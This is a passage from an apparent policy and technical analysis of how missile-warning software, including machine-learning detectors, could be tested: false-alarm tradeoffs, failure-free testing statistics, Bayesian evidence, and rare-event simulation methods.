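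Russian rules may loosen in a similar way. According to a study edited by Podvig and quoted in the supplement by Barrett and colleagues, Russia can issue a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria and longer tracking. Russian doctrine also allows leaders in a crisis to consider launching a first strike if an enemy attacks key parts of the warning or command systems, according to the same study. These descriptions, like Blair's, are decades old, and no public source confirms that they still hold for either country.

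Requiring a warning from only one type of sensor, rather than two, leaves leaders more time to decide. In the supplement's most likely estimates for the United States, leaders have about 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an intercontinental attack if one type of sensor is enough, and 15 if they wait for two. For a submarine-launched missile, they have about three minutes with one type and effectively none with two.

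Barrett and colleagues also count an alarm during a crisis as a serious indication if the crew cannot resolve it before the decision time runs out. They assume that the time a crew needs follows an exponential distribution, and their most likely value for its average is 3.5 minutes. The chance that an alarm outlasts a decision time of *w* minutes is then e^(−*w*/3.5), which is about 40 percent for a submarine-launched missile and 0.3 percent for an intercontinental one. At the 1983 rate of possible-threat conferences, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 of them. About eight would go unresolved in time if all seemed to involve submarine-launched missiles, and probably none would if all seemed to involve intercontinental ones.

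The full model by Barrett and colleagues puts the average chance of a mistaken US or Russian launch at 2 percent a year, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent. About half the risk comes from crises, though they fill less than 0.2 percent of the time in the model. The absolute figures deserve little weight because no leader has faced such a false alarm in a crisis, so the model treats every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, with an average of 50 percent. It also uses warning conference rates from 1977 to 1983. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to look at ranges and trends instead of single values.

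### How launch posture changes the costs

The harm from a missed detection depends on what a country could still do after being hit. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985), in *Warning Systems and Defense Policy*, compared four response policies, including launch on impact and launch under attack, and argued that the choice depends partly on how reliable the warning is. The policy also determines how reliable the warning has to be.

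Falcone and colleagues trace the American option of launching before impact to the 1970s, when planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy vulnerable silos and command posts and leave the country unable to retaliate. They consider that fear outdated. Besides the simulations in which hundreds of silo-based missiles survive, they cite an analysis finding that the United States would have more warheads per target after a Russian first strike than before it, because many Russian silos would already be empty and no longer worth hitting. On this view, a missed warning would be terrible but would not prevent retaliation.

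The opposing argument is mainly about whether command would survive an attack. Nautilus Institute's *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* reports the argument that nobody could be certain the command system would still work after an attack, and that any retaliation would be much less effective. Surviving missiles wouldn't help if nobody could order their launch. According to Barrett, some Russian analysts also argue for launching on warning because Russia's forces might not survive a disarming strike. If an enemy believes that waiting would leave a country helpless, a slow or insensitive warning system could make an attack more likely.

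The best threshold is 5.5 when a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, and it would rise to 5.9 if survivable forces made a miss a tenth as harmful. The system would then miss 45 percent of attacks instead of 30, and false alarms would fall about ninefold. But false alarms also do less harm when a country plans to wait for proof, because they no longer lead to an irreversible launch. If their harm fell by a larger factor than the harm of a miss, the threshold should go down. A lower threshold would suit "decide-under-attack", the cancelable order that Falcone and colleagues favor, because a president could ready submarines and land-based missiles on early evidence while keeping bombers on the ground.

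The case for waiting seems stronger for the United States than for a country with fewer survivable weapons, though the doubt about command remains serious. More time would help under either policy. In Barrett and colleagues' model, the median yearly chance of a mistaken launch would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, with no change in the sensors.

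Independent reviewers with access to classified records could narrow the dispute. They would need the maximum error rates the military accepts for each response, the current confirmation rules for a crisis, and assessments of how many weapons and communication links would survive if a president waited. An exercise could show how far crews move their thresholds in a crisis. Crews would judge the same mix of simulated attacks and harmless events under calm and crisis conditions, and evaluators would compare the rates of false alarms and misses. If false alarms rose in the crisis while misses fell, the crews had probably lowered their threshold. If both rose, they had become worse at telling an attack from a harmless event.

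## What failure-free testing can prove

Once officials set a maximum error rate, someone has to show that a system stays below it. The most direct evidence is a long test with no failures, and how much it proves depends mainly on its length.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95 percent confidence, testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would be only 5 percent likely:

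(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10, 299 show that it is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 show that it is below 1 in 1,000. The rule also applies to time, so *t* years without a failure show that the failure rate is below 3/*t* per year.

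95 percent confidence means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. The probability that a system meets the limit after passing isn't necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on how likely that seemed before the test.

| Claim | Clean record needed | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer than one false attack report in 1,000 years | 3,000 years | 3,000 years |
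| False alarm chance below 1 in a million per event | 3 million harmless events | 38 years at 78,000 candidate tracks a year |
| At least 99.9 percent detection | 3,000 real launches | 46 years at 65 launches a year |

These targets are illustrative, and the yearly numbers of tracks and launches come from Sodders's figures for about 2023. If Hayes's higher count of 6 to 20 missiles a shift is right, observing 3,000 launches would take only 150 to 500 shifts, less than a year at a station that works around the clock.

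The first target is just as hard to prove when testers count tracks instead of years. At 78,000 tracks a year, a false alarm chance of 1 in a million per track means a false alarm about every 13 years. To show a rate below one false alarm per 1,000 years, testers would need 234 million tracks without a false alarm, which would take 3,000 years to arrive.

The rule also gives an upper limit on the miss rate of Northrop Grumman's filter, which discarded no real event in a test on more than 100,000 tracks. If only about 80 of those tracks were real, the filter could still be discarding up to 1 real track in 27. If half of all the tracks were real, the limit would be about 1 in 17,000.

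A failure-free test can also reject a good system. A system that averages one false alarm in 3,000 years is three times better than the first target requires, but it has only a 37 percent chance of passing a 3,000-year test. A system needs a true rate of about one false alarm in 58,000 years to have a 95 percent chance of passing. Testers could allow one failure and extend the test to about 4,700 years, but they would have to decide this in advance. If they restart the count after every failure, even a poor system will eventually produce a failure-free run of any length.

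### When the trials don't count in full

The rule assumes independent trials, unchanged software and test conditions like those of actual use.

Trials are not independent if one condition can cause many failures, as difficult lighting reportedly did in the Soviet alarm of September 1983. If false tracks come in groups of ten that the software gets either all right or all wrong, 3 million tracks count as only 300,000 independent trials. A sun angle that occurs once a year appears only once in a year-long test, however many tracks the test includes. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims.

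Retraining a machine learning model changes the software. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. A model that developers retrain every year can therefore accumulate at most one year of failure-free evidence. That year shows only that the model produces fewer than three false alarms a year and, at 65 launches a year, misses fewer than about 5 percent of launches.

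Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recorded tracks through the new version. This works only if they did not train on those recordings or use them to choose between versions. Suppose they try 20 versions, each with a failure rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing, so if the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one passes by luck.

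A new missile type changes the conditions of use, so detecting three thousand existing missiles without a miss puts no statistical limit on the miss rate for the new type. If the software missed every missile of the new type and that type made up 1 percent of later launches, the overall miss rate would be at least 1 percent, ten times the limit the test had apparently established. The new type's share could be much higher, because an attacker could choose to fire only that type.

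### Why more testing is not enough

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made the classic case against relying on tests to demonstrate extreme reliability. They worked at NASA, where a typical requirement was a failure probability of 1 in a billion for a 10-hour flight. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once.

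They then considered two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In data from one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs they examined, this wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

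The other shortcut is redundancy. Suppose three separately written programs run once a second and vote, and each fails once in a million runs. If they fail independently, the system fails in about 1 hour in 100 million. If their failures are correlated, it could fail in as many as 1 hour in 100. Testers would have to measure shared failures directly, which is as hard as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli also cite an experiment in which 27 versions of a program, run on a million inputs, failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers would face the same difficulty in measuring the share of false alarms that appear on both infrared and radar.

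A limit of one false alarm in 1,000 years is a probability of about 1 in 9 million per hour, close to the boundary of "ultrareliability". That is much less demanding than the aviation target, but test hours are harder to accumulate for missile warning. An airline can accumulate hours on thousands of aircraft at once. Running 10,000 copies of the warning software would not add independent test hours, because every copy would receive the same data about the same sky.

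Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can process them quickly in a test. Missile warning partly fits this exception. A single computer that takes a tenth of a second per track could process 234 million tracks in nine months, but the sensors supply only about 78,000 independent recorded tracks a year. Simulation can generate more, but then the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

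Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by calculating the chance of future success. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t*₀ years without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* years is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Ten years without a failure therefore give even odds of another ten, but only about a 1 percent chance of another 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that an observer with strong prior evidence could be more confident. They doubted that a developer's good record could provide such evidence, because after *n* successes in *n* projects, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 90 percent after eight successes. For missile warning, each "success" would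 have to be a system known to have met the target, and no system has been observed long enough to establish that.

They were also skeptical of repairs, because a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit on the harm it could do. The same worry applies to retraining, which changes many parts of a model at once. They suggested designing the surroundings so that safety doesn't depend on ultra-reliable software. In missile warning, a separate radar check or a policy of waiting for proof of an attack could do this.

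### How much prior evidence would help

Conservative Bayesian inference partly answers these arguments. An assessor specifies only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, and the method finds the lowest confidence consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied it to self-driving cars. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that a car kills people no more often than human drivers do. An assessor who was already 90 percent confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need only 69 million miles, while one who was 10 percent confident of this would need 476 million.

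Let *θ* be the prior confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious goal *ε*, and let *p* be the higher rate that the test must rule out. The worst case is that the rate is exactly *ε* if the developers met their goal and just above *p* if they didn't. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the system is good enough are at least [*θ*/(1 − *θ*)] × e^(*n*(*p* − *ε*)). For 95 percent confidence, those odds must reach 19 to 1, so the number of trials needed is:

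*n* ≈ ln[19 × (1 − *θ*)/*θ*] / (*p* − *ε*)

Suppose testers want to show fewer than one false alarm in 1,000 years, and the developers aimed for one in 100,000 years. The table gives the number of years of testing without a false alarm needed to show this.

| Prior confidence that the developers met their goal | Clean years needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 5,200 |
| 50 percent | 3,000 |
| 90 percent | 750 |
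| 94 percent | 190 |
| 94.95 percent | 11 |

For the test to finish in about a decade, the assessor would have to be 94.95 percent confident before it began. The test would raise that confidence only to 95 percent, so nearly all of it would come from the prior evidence.

The method helps much more with missed detections. Under the rule of three, it takes about 300 launches without a miss to show a 99 percent detection rate. With 90 percent prior confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, about 75 would be enough, which would take about 14 months at 65 launches a year.

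It is harder to justify 90 percent confidence in a machine learning model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers can't yet prove such software correct. They expect strong prior confidence to come from simpler safety systems around it, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A conventional radar check that the model can't override might provide that confidence, as long as the two don't share a fault.

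Assessors can also use the method to carry evidence over to a retrained model. In the self-driving example, suppose the first version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. At 99 percent confidence it needs 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million, more than the original did. The formula gives similar proportions for a detector that must miss fewer than 1 launch in 1,000. The first version would need about 750 launches without a miss, and its replacement would need about 200 if the assessor is 99 percent confident that it is no worse, or 1,900 at 80 percent. At 65 launches a year, testing the replacement would take about 3 years in the first case and 29 in the second.

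Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a self-driving car whose software stayed the same while the season changed. With 90 percent confidence that the new conditions were no worse, 1,000 failure-free trials from the old season provided as much evidence as about 120 from the new one. They list retraining as another change that makes old evidence uncertain, but leave changes to the system itself for future work.

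A "conservative" calculation can still be misleading. Salako and Muhammad (2025) point out in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the most cautious assumption depends on the claim being assessed. The worst case for bounding the failure rate may not be the worst case for predicting ten years without a failure.

Counting false alarms and missed detections together can also mislead, because having less information can make a claim look stronger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compares two assessors who have each seen a classifier fail once. Neither has evidence for a minimum rate of either error. The first knows whether the failure was a false alarm or a miss, and in the worst case no amount of failure-free testing can restore that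 assessor's confidence. The second knows only that a failure occurred and can eventually regain confidence.

In missile warning, a combined error rate could be very misleading. In the earlier peacetime example, about one event in 3 million was an attack, so a system that never reported an attack would be wrong only about once in 3 million events, even though it missed every attack.

### Newer guarantees for learned systems

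Testing each stage of a process separately can prove a much lower failure rate than testing the whole process. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several stages. A false track must also pass several checks before it becomes an attack report. Suppose there are four checks, and each stops all ten false reports in its own test. The paper's method then puts the chance that a false report passes all four below about 6 in 100,000, with 97.5 percent confidence. Forty tests of the whole chain without a failure would show only that the chance is below 9 percent.

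That large gain assumes that each check remains as reliable when a false report has already passed the others as it was when tested alone. The tests don't verify this. A common-cause failure would break the assumption, and testers who examine each stage separately may never see one.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li et al., 2026) presents a way to estimate the chance that the next trial will reveal a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. Testers can check the estimate after every trial and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the guarantee. In an experiment with recorded sessions of AI coding agents, it took 3,045 sessions on average to bring the upper limit on that chance below 10 percent. A limit of 10 percent would help testers decide whether to keep looking for bugs, but it is far above 1 in a million.

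The method can also correct for differences between test and use by giving more weight to cases that are rarer in the test than in use. Testers must know how much rarer those cases are, and weighting cannot make up for a case that never appears in the test, such as a nuclear attack. Li and colleagues also note that if a failure rate could change arbitrarily from one trial to the next, past trials would provide no information about future ones. An enemy trying to defeat the detector could cause such a change.

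*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines tests with mathematical proof to reduce the number of trials needed. In the paper's example, a single automated proof covers 99.43 percent of the inputs a program will receive, so all the sampling can go to the remaining 0.57 percent. On some programs with rare failures, the method needed up to 100 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The tool requires a known distribution of inputs and works best on simple arithmetic and logic, so it seems better suited to the code that counts missiles or formats warning messages than to a neural network.

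Some methods of bounding a failure rate require more trials than necessary. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems, relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula it describes as very conservative. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 1.5 million clean trials with that formula, while the exact calculation takes 3,000. A regulator who required Hoeffding's inequality could reject a good detector for lack of data.

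### Foreign launches and shadow operation

Shadow operation means running a new system on live data without letting its output affect decisions. It is good at exposing bad systems. A system that averaged ten false alarms a year would have only a 5 percent chance of completing its first 16 weeks without one.

Whether shadow operation can provide enough evidence to approve a system depends on what the system's reports would trigger. The table uses the illustrative thresholds from the previous section.

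| Response | False alarms allowed | Clean shadow operation needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alert bomber crews | 2 a year | 18 months |
| Send bombers into the air | 1 in 46 years | 140 years |
| Advise the president that an attack is under way | 1 in 16,000 years | 48,000 years |

A trial of practical length could therefore support using the software for the lowest-level response, while people and separate sensors control the others. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a similar approach in aviation, where test flights can justify a few months of service with a small fleet, and that service then provides the evidence for a larger one. A warning system has no fleet to expand, but officials could renew its approval a year at a time. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for ten years without failure has a 91 percent chance of running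 for an eleventh without one.

Testers could use routine foreign launches to measure how often the software detects known missiles, how quickly it reports them and how well it estimates their paths. They would need a list of launches from a source other than the current warning system. Otherwise, a launch that both the old and the new software missed would not count as a miss. They would also need to group results from similar launches, since 20 rockets fired in one exercise in the same sky conditions may be closer to one independent trial than to 20.

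These launches can't show whether the software would recognize a nuclear attack, because none of them is a nuclear attack. A program that labeled every launch "not an attack" would have a perfect record in shadow operation. The launches also don't show how the software would perform if hundreds of missiles launched at once. Turner's calculation for a 20-missile attack assumed that the software would miss each missile independently. If one unfamiliar feature caused the software to miss all 20, a good record on single launches would give little assurance that it would detect the attack.

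To judge how much testing has shown, outside reviewers would need to know how many real launches and harmless tracks each software version has processed since its last retraining, broken down by missile type and grouped by shared conditions. An independent office could keep a set of recordings that developers never see, run every new version on it, and report only whether the version passed. Even a pass-or-fail result would help developers choose between versions, so the office would need to keep adding new recordings.

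## Simulating the failures too rare to observe

Recordings of real events accumulate too slowly to prove a very low error rate, but a simulator can produce as many events as testers have computing time for. It can combine clouds, ground, sunlight, sensor noise and sometimes a rocket plume into a synthetic infrared image like one a satellite would record. Testers feed the image to the warning software and check its output. *Rare-event simulation* steers these trials toward failures and corrects the results for that bias, so testers can estimate a very small probability from a manageable number of runs.

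### The cost of plain simulation

In plain simulation, usually called Monte Carlo simulation, testers draw the conditions for each run at random, with the same frequencies as in reality, and count the failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *N* runs produce about *Np* failures. That count varies by roughly its own square root, so the typical relative error is:

1/√(*Np*)

Reducing the estimate's relative error to 10 percent therefore takes about 100 failures. If *p* is 1 in a million, seeing that many takes about 100 million runs, which is also the figure in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). Cutting the error to 1 percent would take 10 billion runs (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013, *The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*).

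The time and money needed for 100 million runs depend on how long each run takes. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a self-driving truck at about 47 seconds a run. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one machine about 150 years. Their cloud computing cost $1.20 an hour, so the runs would cost about $1.6 million, which a defense ministry could easily pay. But estimating a rate of one false alarm in 1,000 years, or about 1 in 78 million per candidate track, would cost some $120 million, and testers would have to repeat the work every time developers retrained the model.

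Plain simulation is still useful when it is computationally feasible. In *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, Zuev (2015) calls it very robust and notes that engineers often use it to check faster methods.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Suppose sunlight glints off high cloud at an awkward angle in 1 of every 10,000 harmless scenes. The software mistakes 1 in 100 of these glints for an attack and makes no other mistakes, so its false alarm probability is 1 in a million per scene. Importance sampling estimates that probability in four steps:

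1. Testers make the dangerous conditions more common. Here they put a glint in half the scenes.
2. They run the simulator and record the failures.
3. They give each failure a weight, which is the real probability of its conditions divided by their probability in the simulation. Here that is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000.
4. They add up the weights and divide by the number of runs.

In 20,000 runs, about 10,000 scenes have a glint, and about 100 of those cause a false alarm. Multiplying 100 by 1/5,000 and dividing by the 20,000 runs gives a false alarm rate of 1 in a million. The error is about 10 percent, as before, but with 5,000 times fewer runs.

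This works only if testers steer toward every important kind of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls it "under-coverage" when steered runs rarely reach failures that matter in reality. Suppose a second cause, unrelated to glints, also produces 1 false alarm in a million scenes. The 10,000 scenes without a glint have only a 1 percent chance of including one. So 99 times out of 100, the testers would report half the true rate and have no sign that anything was wrong. If the scenes did include one, that failure would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate to about 50 times the true rate.

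Testers often don't know which conditions to make more common, and the cross-entropy method finds them automatically. It starts with ordinary runs and keeps those that came closest to failure, typically the top 1 to 10 percent. It then shifts the distribution of conditions toward those runs, using the weights from importance sampling, and repeats until failures are common. A final round of importance sampling estimates the failure rate. Cross-entropy measures how far the shifted distribution is from the ideal one, which would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities.

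Kroese and colleagues tested this method on a project with ten tasks of random length, each lasting one unit of time on average. They wanted to estimate the probability that the longest chain of dependent tasks would last at least 20 units. Over five rounds of 100,000 runs, the method raised the average length of some tasks to about four units but barely changed the average for a task that lay only on a short chain. A final million runs gave an estimate of 1.72 in a million, with an error of about 2 percent. A million runs without the method gave 3 in a million with an error of 60 percent, and reducing that error to 2 percent would have taken about 1.5 billion runs.

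The method becomes less reliable as the number of random inputs grows. In another of their examples, with 80 inputs, the method's estimate was more than 60 percent too low, but its reported error was 30 percent. A synthetic scene may have thousands of random inputs, so testers shouldn't rely on the method's own error estimate without checking it another way.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation splits a rare failure into a series of more common steps. It requires a measure of how close each run came to failing. For false alarms, the detector's own score can be used as that measure.

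Testers begin with a batch of plain runs and find the score that only the top tenth exceed. They use those top runs as starting points for a new batch. For each new run, they change the conditions slightly at random, favoring realistic conditions, and keep the change only if the score stays above the cutoff. The second batch therefore consists entirely of scenes from the top tenth. The top tenth of that batch represents the top 1 in 100 of all scenes, and after six stages the testers reach 1 in a million:

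0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

With *n* runs in a stage, the squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1*n*), or 9/*n*. If the six stages are independent, their squared errors add up to 54/*n*. For an overall relative error of 10 percent, 54/*n* must equal 0.01, which requires 5,400 runs per stage and 32,400 in all, about 3,000 times fewer than plain simulation.

That is the ideal case, because each run after the first stage is an altered copy of an earlier one, and Zuev explains that the more alike the runs are, the less each one adds. If this similarity tripled the squared error in the last five stages, the total would rise to 86,400 runs, still far below 100 million. In one of Zuev's own tests, the true probability was 1 in 10 billion, and 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 in 10 billion.

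The method depends on scores rising gradually toward failure. Brighter glare may steadily raise the score until the software reports a missile, so the stages can follow that rise. But a switch may have no effect on the score until somebody flips it, and subset simulation would be no better than plain simulation at finding that kind of failure. According to *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test self-driving cars already use similar techniques, and they also see large numbers of variables as a key limitation.

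### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks for testers who can't see inside a system: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur. Adaptive stress testing does the second, using a learning algorithm to control the random disturbances in a simulator and search for the most probable sequence that ends in failure.

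*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. As in missile warning, the system must judge sensor data within seconds, its serious failures are very rare, and making it more cautious produces more unnecessary alerts.

For encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions came from a statistical model based on US radar data. The algorithm controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following the system's advice. It received a reward if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically, which counts as a near mid-air collision. If they didn't, it received a penalty equal to their closest distance. Less probable maneuvers also brought larger penalties, so after finding one near mid-air collision, the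 algorithm kept looking for a more likely one.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, plain simulation with the same computing time found none. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the advice came but before the pilots reacted, so following the advice brought them closer. In some three-aircraft cases, conflicting messages between the aircraft led the system to tell all three to follow the same climb rate. The developers already knew about that fault and were working on it.

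Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X beside the older system it was due to replace, looking for encounters in which only one of them failed. Among 2,700 starting positions, they found 10 that led to a failure of ACAS X alone and 22 that led to a failure of the older system alone. A missile warning agency could use the same technique to find events that a new version gets wrong and the old one got right, even if the new version is better overall.

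The 18 percent is much higher than the failure rate of ACAS X because the search was designed to find near-collisions. In about 6 million encounters drawn from the same statistical model, a later version had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700, roughly a thousandth of the rate in the search. The 82 searches that found nothing do not show that those encounters were safe, since the algorithm may have missed a failure.

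The truck study shows how widely such figures can differ. Warner and colleagues added errors to the truck's estimate of a nearby vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in front. Plain simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 runs, and a generative model trained to produce varied failures did so in 3.1 percent of 300 runs. The stress test tended to repeat one pattern, while the generative model found more varied and more probable failures. Only the plain simulation result gives an upper bound on the failure rate, which by the rule of three is about 1 in 670 if the assumed sensor errors are realistic.

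Some newer methods combine searching for failures with estimating how often they occur. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) repeatedly fits a statistical model to the results of earlier runs and uses it to predict where failures lie. This reduces the number of runs needed, which helps when each run takes a lot of computation, but errors in the fitted model can affect the estimated failure rate.

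### Extending the scores beyond the data

Extreme value methods need no simulator. They fit a curve to the highest scores in the recorded data and extend it to scores that nobody has seen. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain the theory behind this. Under mild conditions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high enough cutoff approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. For a cutoff *u* and a warning threshold *t*, this gives:

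P(score > *t*) ≈ P(score > *u*) × [1 + *ξ*(*t* − *u*)/*σ*]^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale of the excesses and *ξ* sets the shape of the tail. If *ξ* is positive, very high scores remain fairly likely. If it is zero, the tail shrinks exponentially, and if it is negative, scores have an upper limit.

A small error in *ξ* can greatly change the false alarm estimate. Suppose developers have a year of data containing 78,000 harmless tracks and choose a cutoff that 1 percent of them exceed. They estimate *σ* at 1 point and *ξ* at 0. The warning threshold is 9.2 points above the cutoff. With 780 tracks above the cutoff, the 95 percent range for *ξ* is about −0.07 to 0.07. The table shows how false alarms vary across that range when *σ* is held fixed.

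| Tail shape *ξ* | False alarms per track | Average time between false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.07 | 8 in a million | 19 months |
| 0 | 1 in a million | 13 years |
| −0.07 | 4 in a billion | 3,300 years |

The cutoff is also hard to choose. If it is too high, few observations remain to fit, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary scores that are a poor guide to extreme ones. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 ways to choose it and warn that the choice has to balance a good fit to the available data against good extrapolation.

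For missed detections, the same idea applies to the lowest scores of real launches. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) aim for a miss rate below one divided by the number of known positive examples, which ordinary methods can't guarantee. They set the threshold some distance beyond the most extreme known example. Ten years of launches would provide about 650 examples at the rate used earlier, and their rule of thumb would base that distance on only about 25 of them. They acknowledge that their assumptions are difficult and sometimes impossible to verify. One mislabeled example can shift the threshold, and the method may work poorly when the examples form several distinct groups, as different missile types might.

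All these methods assume that the unseen extremes continue the pattern of the observed ones. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018), which predicts crashes from near misses, expresses this as an assumption that the process is "sufficiently smooth". A fault that produces an attack-like score all at once breaks the assumption. If such a fault affected 1 track in a million, it would double the false alarm rate in the middle row of the table, yet the year's data would have a more than 90 percent chance of containing no example of it.

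*Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection* (2015) warns that a fixed threshold gives a false alarm rate that varies with lighting and other image conditions. In missile warning, a tail fitted to data from summer clouds may likewise not describe winter clouds.

Analysts can check part of an extrapolation by withholding some of the data. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) compared predicted near misses between vehicles with observed ones at several levels of severity. The predictions were reasonable overall but usually too high, and some observed counts fell outside the predicted ranges. Such checks are possible only within the range of the available data. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses an extreme value fit to set a detector's threshold, but tests it only at false alarm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

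### Causes missing from the simulator

A simulator can produce only failures whose causes its builders put into it. A simulator of sensor scenes would have missed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which came from a test scenario and a faulty chip. Suppose the simulated false alarm rate is one per 1,000 years, but causes outside the simulator produce one every 20 years. The true rate is then about one every 20 years, and more runs would not reveal it. The reported error of 10 percent accounts for the randomness of the runs but not for the missing causes.

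Errors in how the simulator models the causes it does include can be just as serious. If it assumes that glints occur in 1 scene in 10,000 but they actually occur in 1 in 1,000, the importance sampling estimate is ten times too low. If sensor noise in the earlier bell-curve example were 10 percent larger than assumed, false alarms at a threshold of 5 would be nearly ten times as common. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that the probability model classical importance sampling needs is rarely available in realistic testing of autonomous systems.

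One partial remedy is to assume the worst conditions that the specification allows. Warner and colleagues treated their assumed sensor noise as an upper limit, so that a truck whose sensors met the specification should do at least as well as the simulated one. This protects against underestimating ordinary noise, but the simulation can still omit a cause of failure.

Testers can check the simulator against recordings that its builders never used. They can simulate each scene with the same sun angle, clouds and sensor position, then compare the detector's scores on the real and synthetic versions. They can recreate recorded launches in the same way and compare the brightness of the plume and the time to detection. They can also insert recorded plumes into recorded backgrounds, so that less of the scene is simulated. Putting twenty plumes in one scene would test whether the software can handle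 many missiles at once. It would not show how an enemy would time and place the launches, or what nuclear explosions would do to the sensors.

These checks would probably catch a 10 percent error in ordinary sensor noise, because thousands of recordings contain that noise. They are much weaker for rare events. Measuring a rate to within 10 percent takes about 100 examples, so a year of 78,000 tracks can confirm the simulator's rates only down to about 1 in 780. An estimate of 1 in a million is about 1,300 times lower, and below 1 in 780 testers have to trust the simulator's physics and its list of causes.

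Simulation is therefore better at rejecting a detector than at approving one. If the software exceeds its false alarm limit in simulated scenes that match real recordings, any causes of false alarms missing from the simulation can only raise the true rate further. A result below the limit shows only that the simulated causes are rare enough.

An independent group could test how reliable a simulated error rate is by freezing the simulator and comparing its predictions with the following year's recordings. The group would count how many harmless tracks exceeded each of several score levels and how many launches fell below them. It would also investigate the highest-scoring harmless tracks and report what share had causes that the simulator lacked. If that share stayed near zero for several years, there would be much stronger reason to trust the simulator on sensor errors, but faults further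 along the warning chain would still need separate tests.

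## How warning systems are tested and red-teamed

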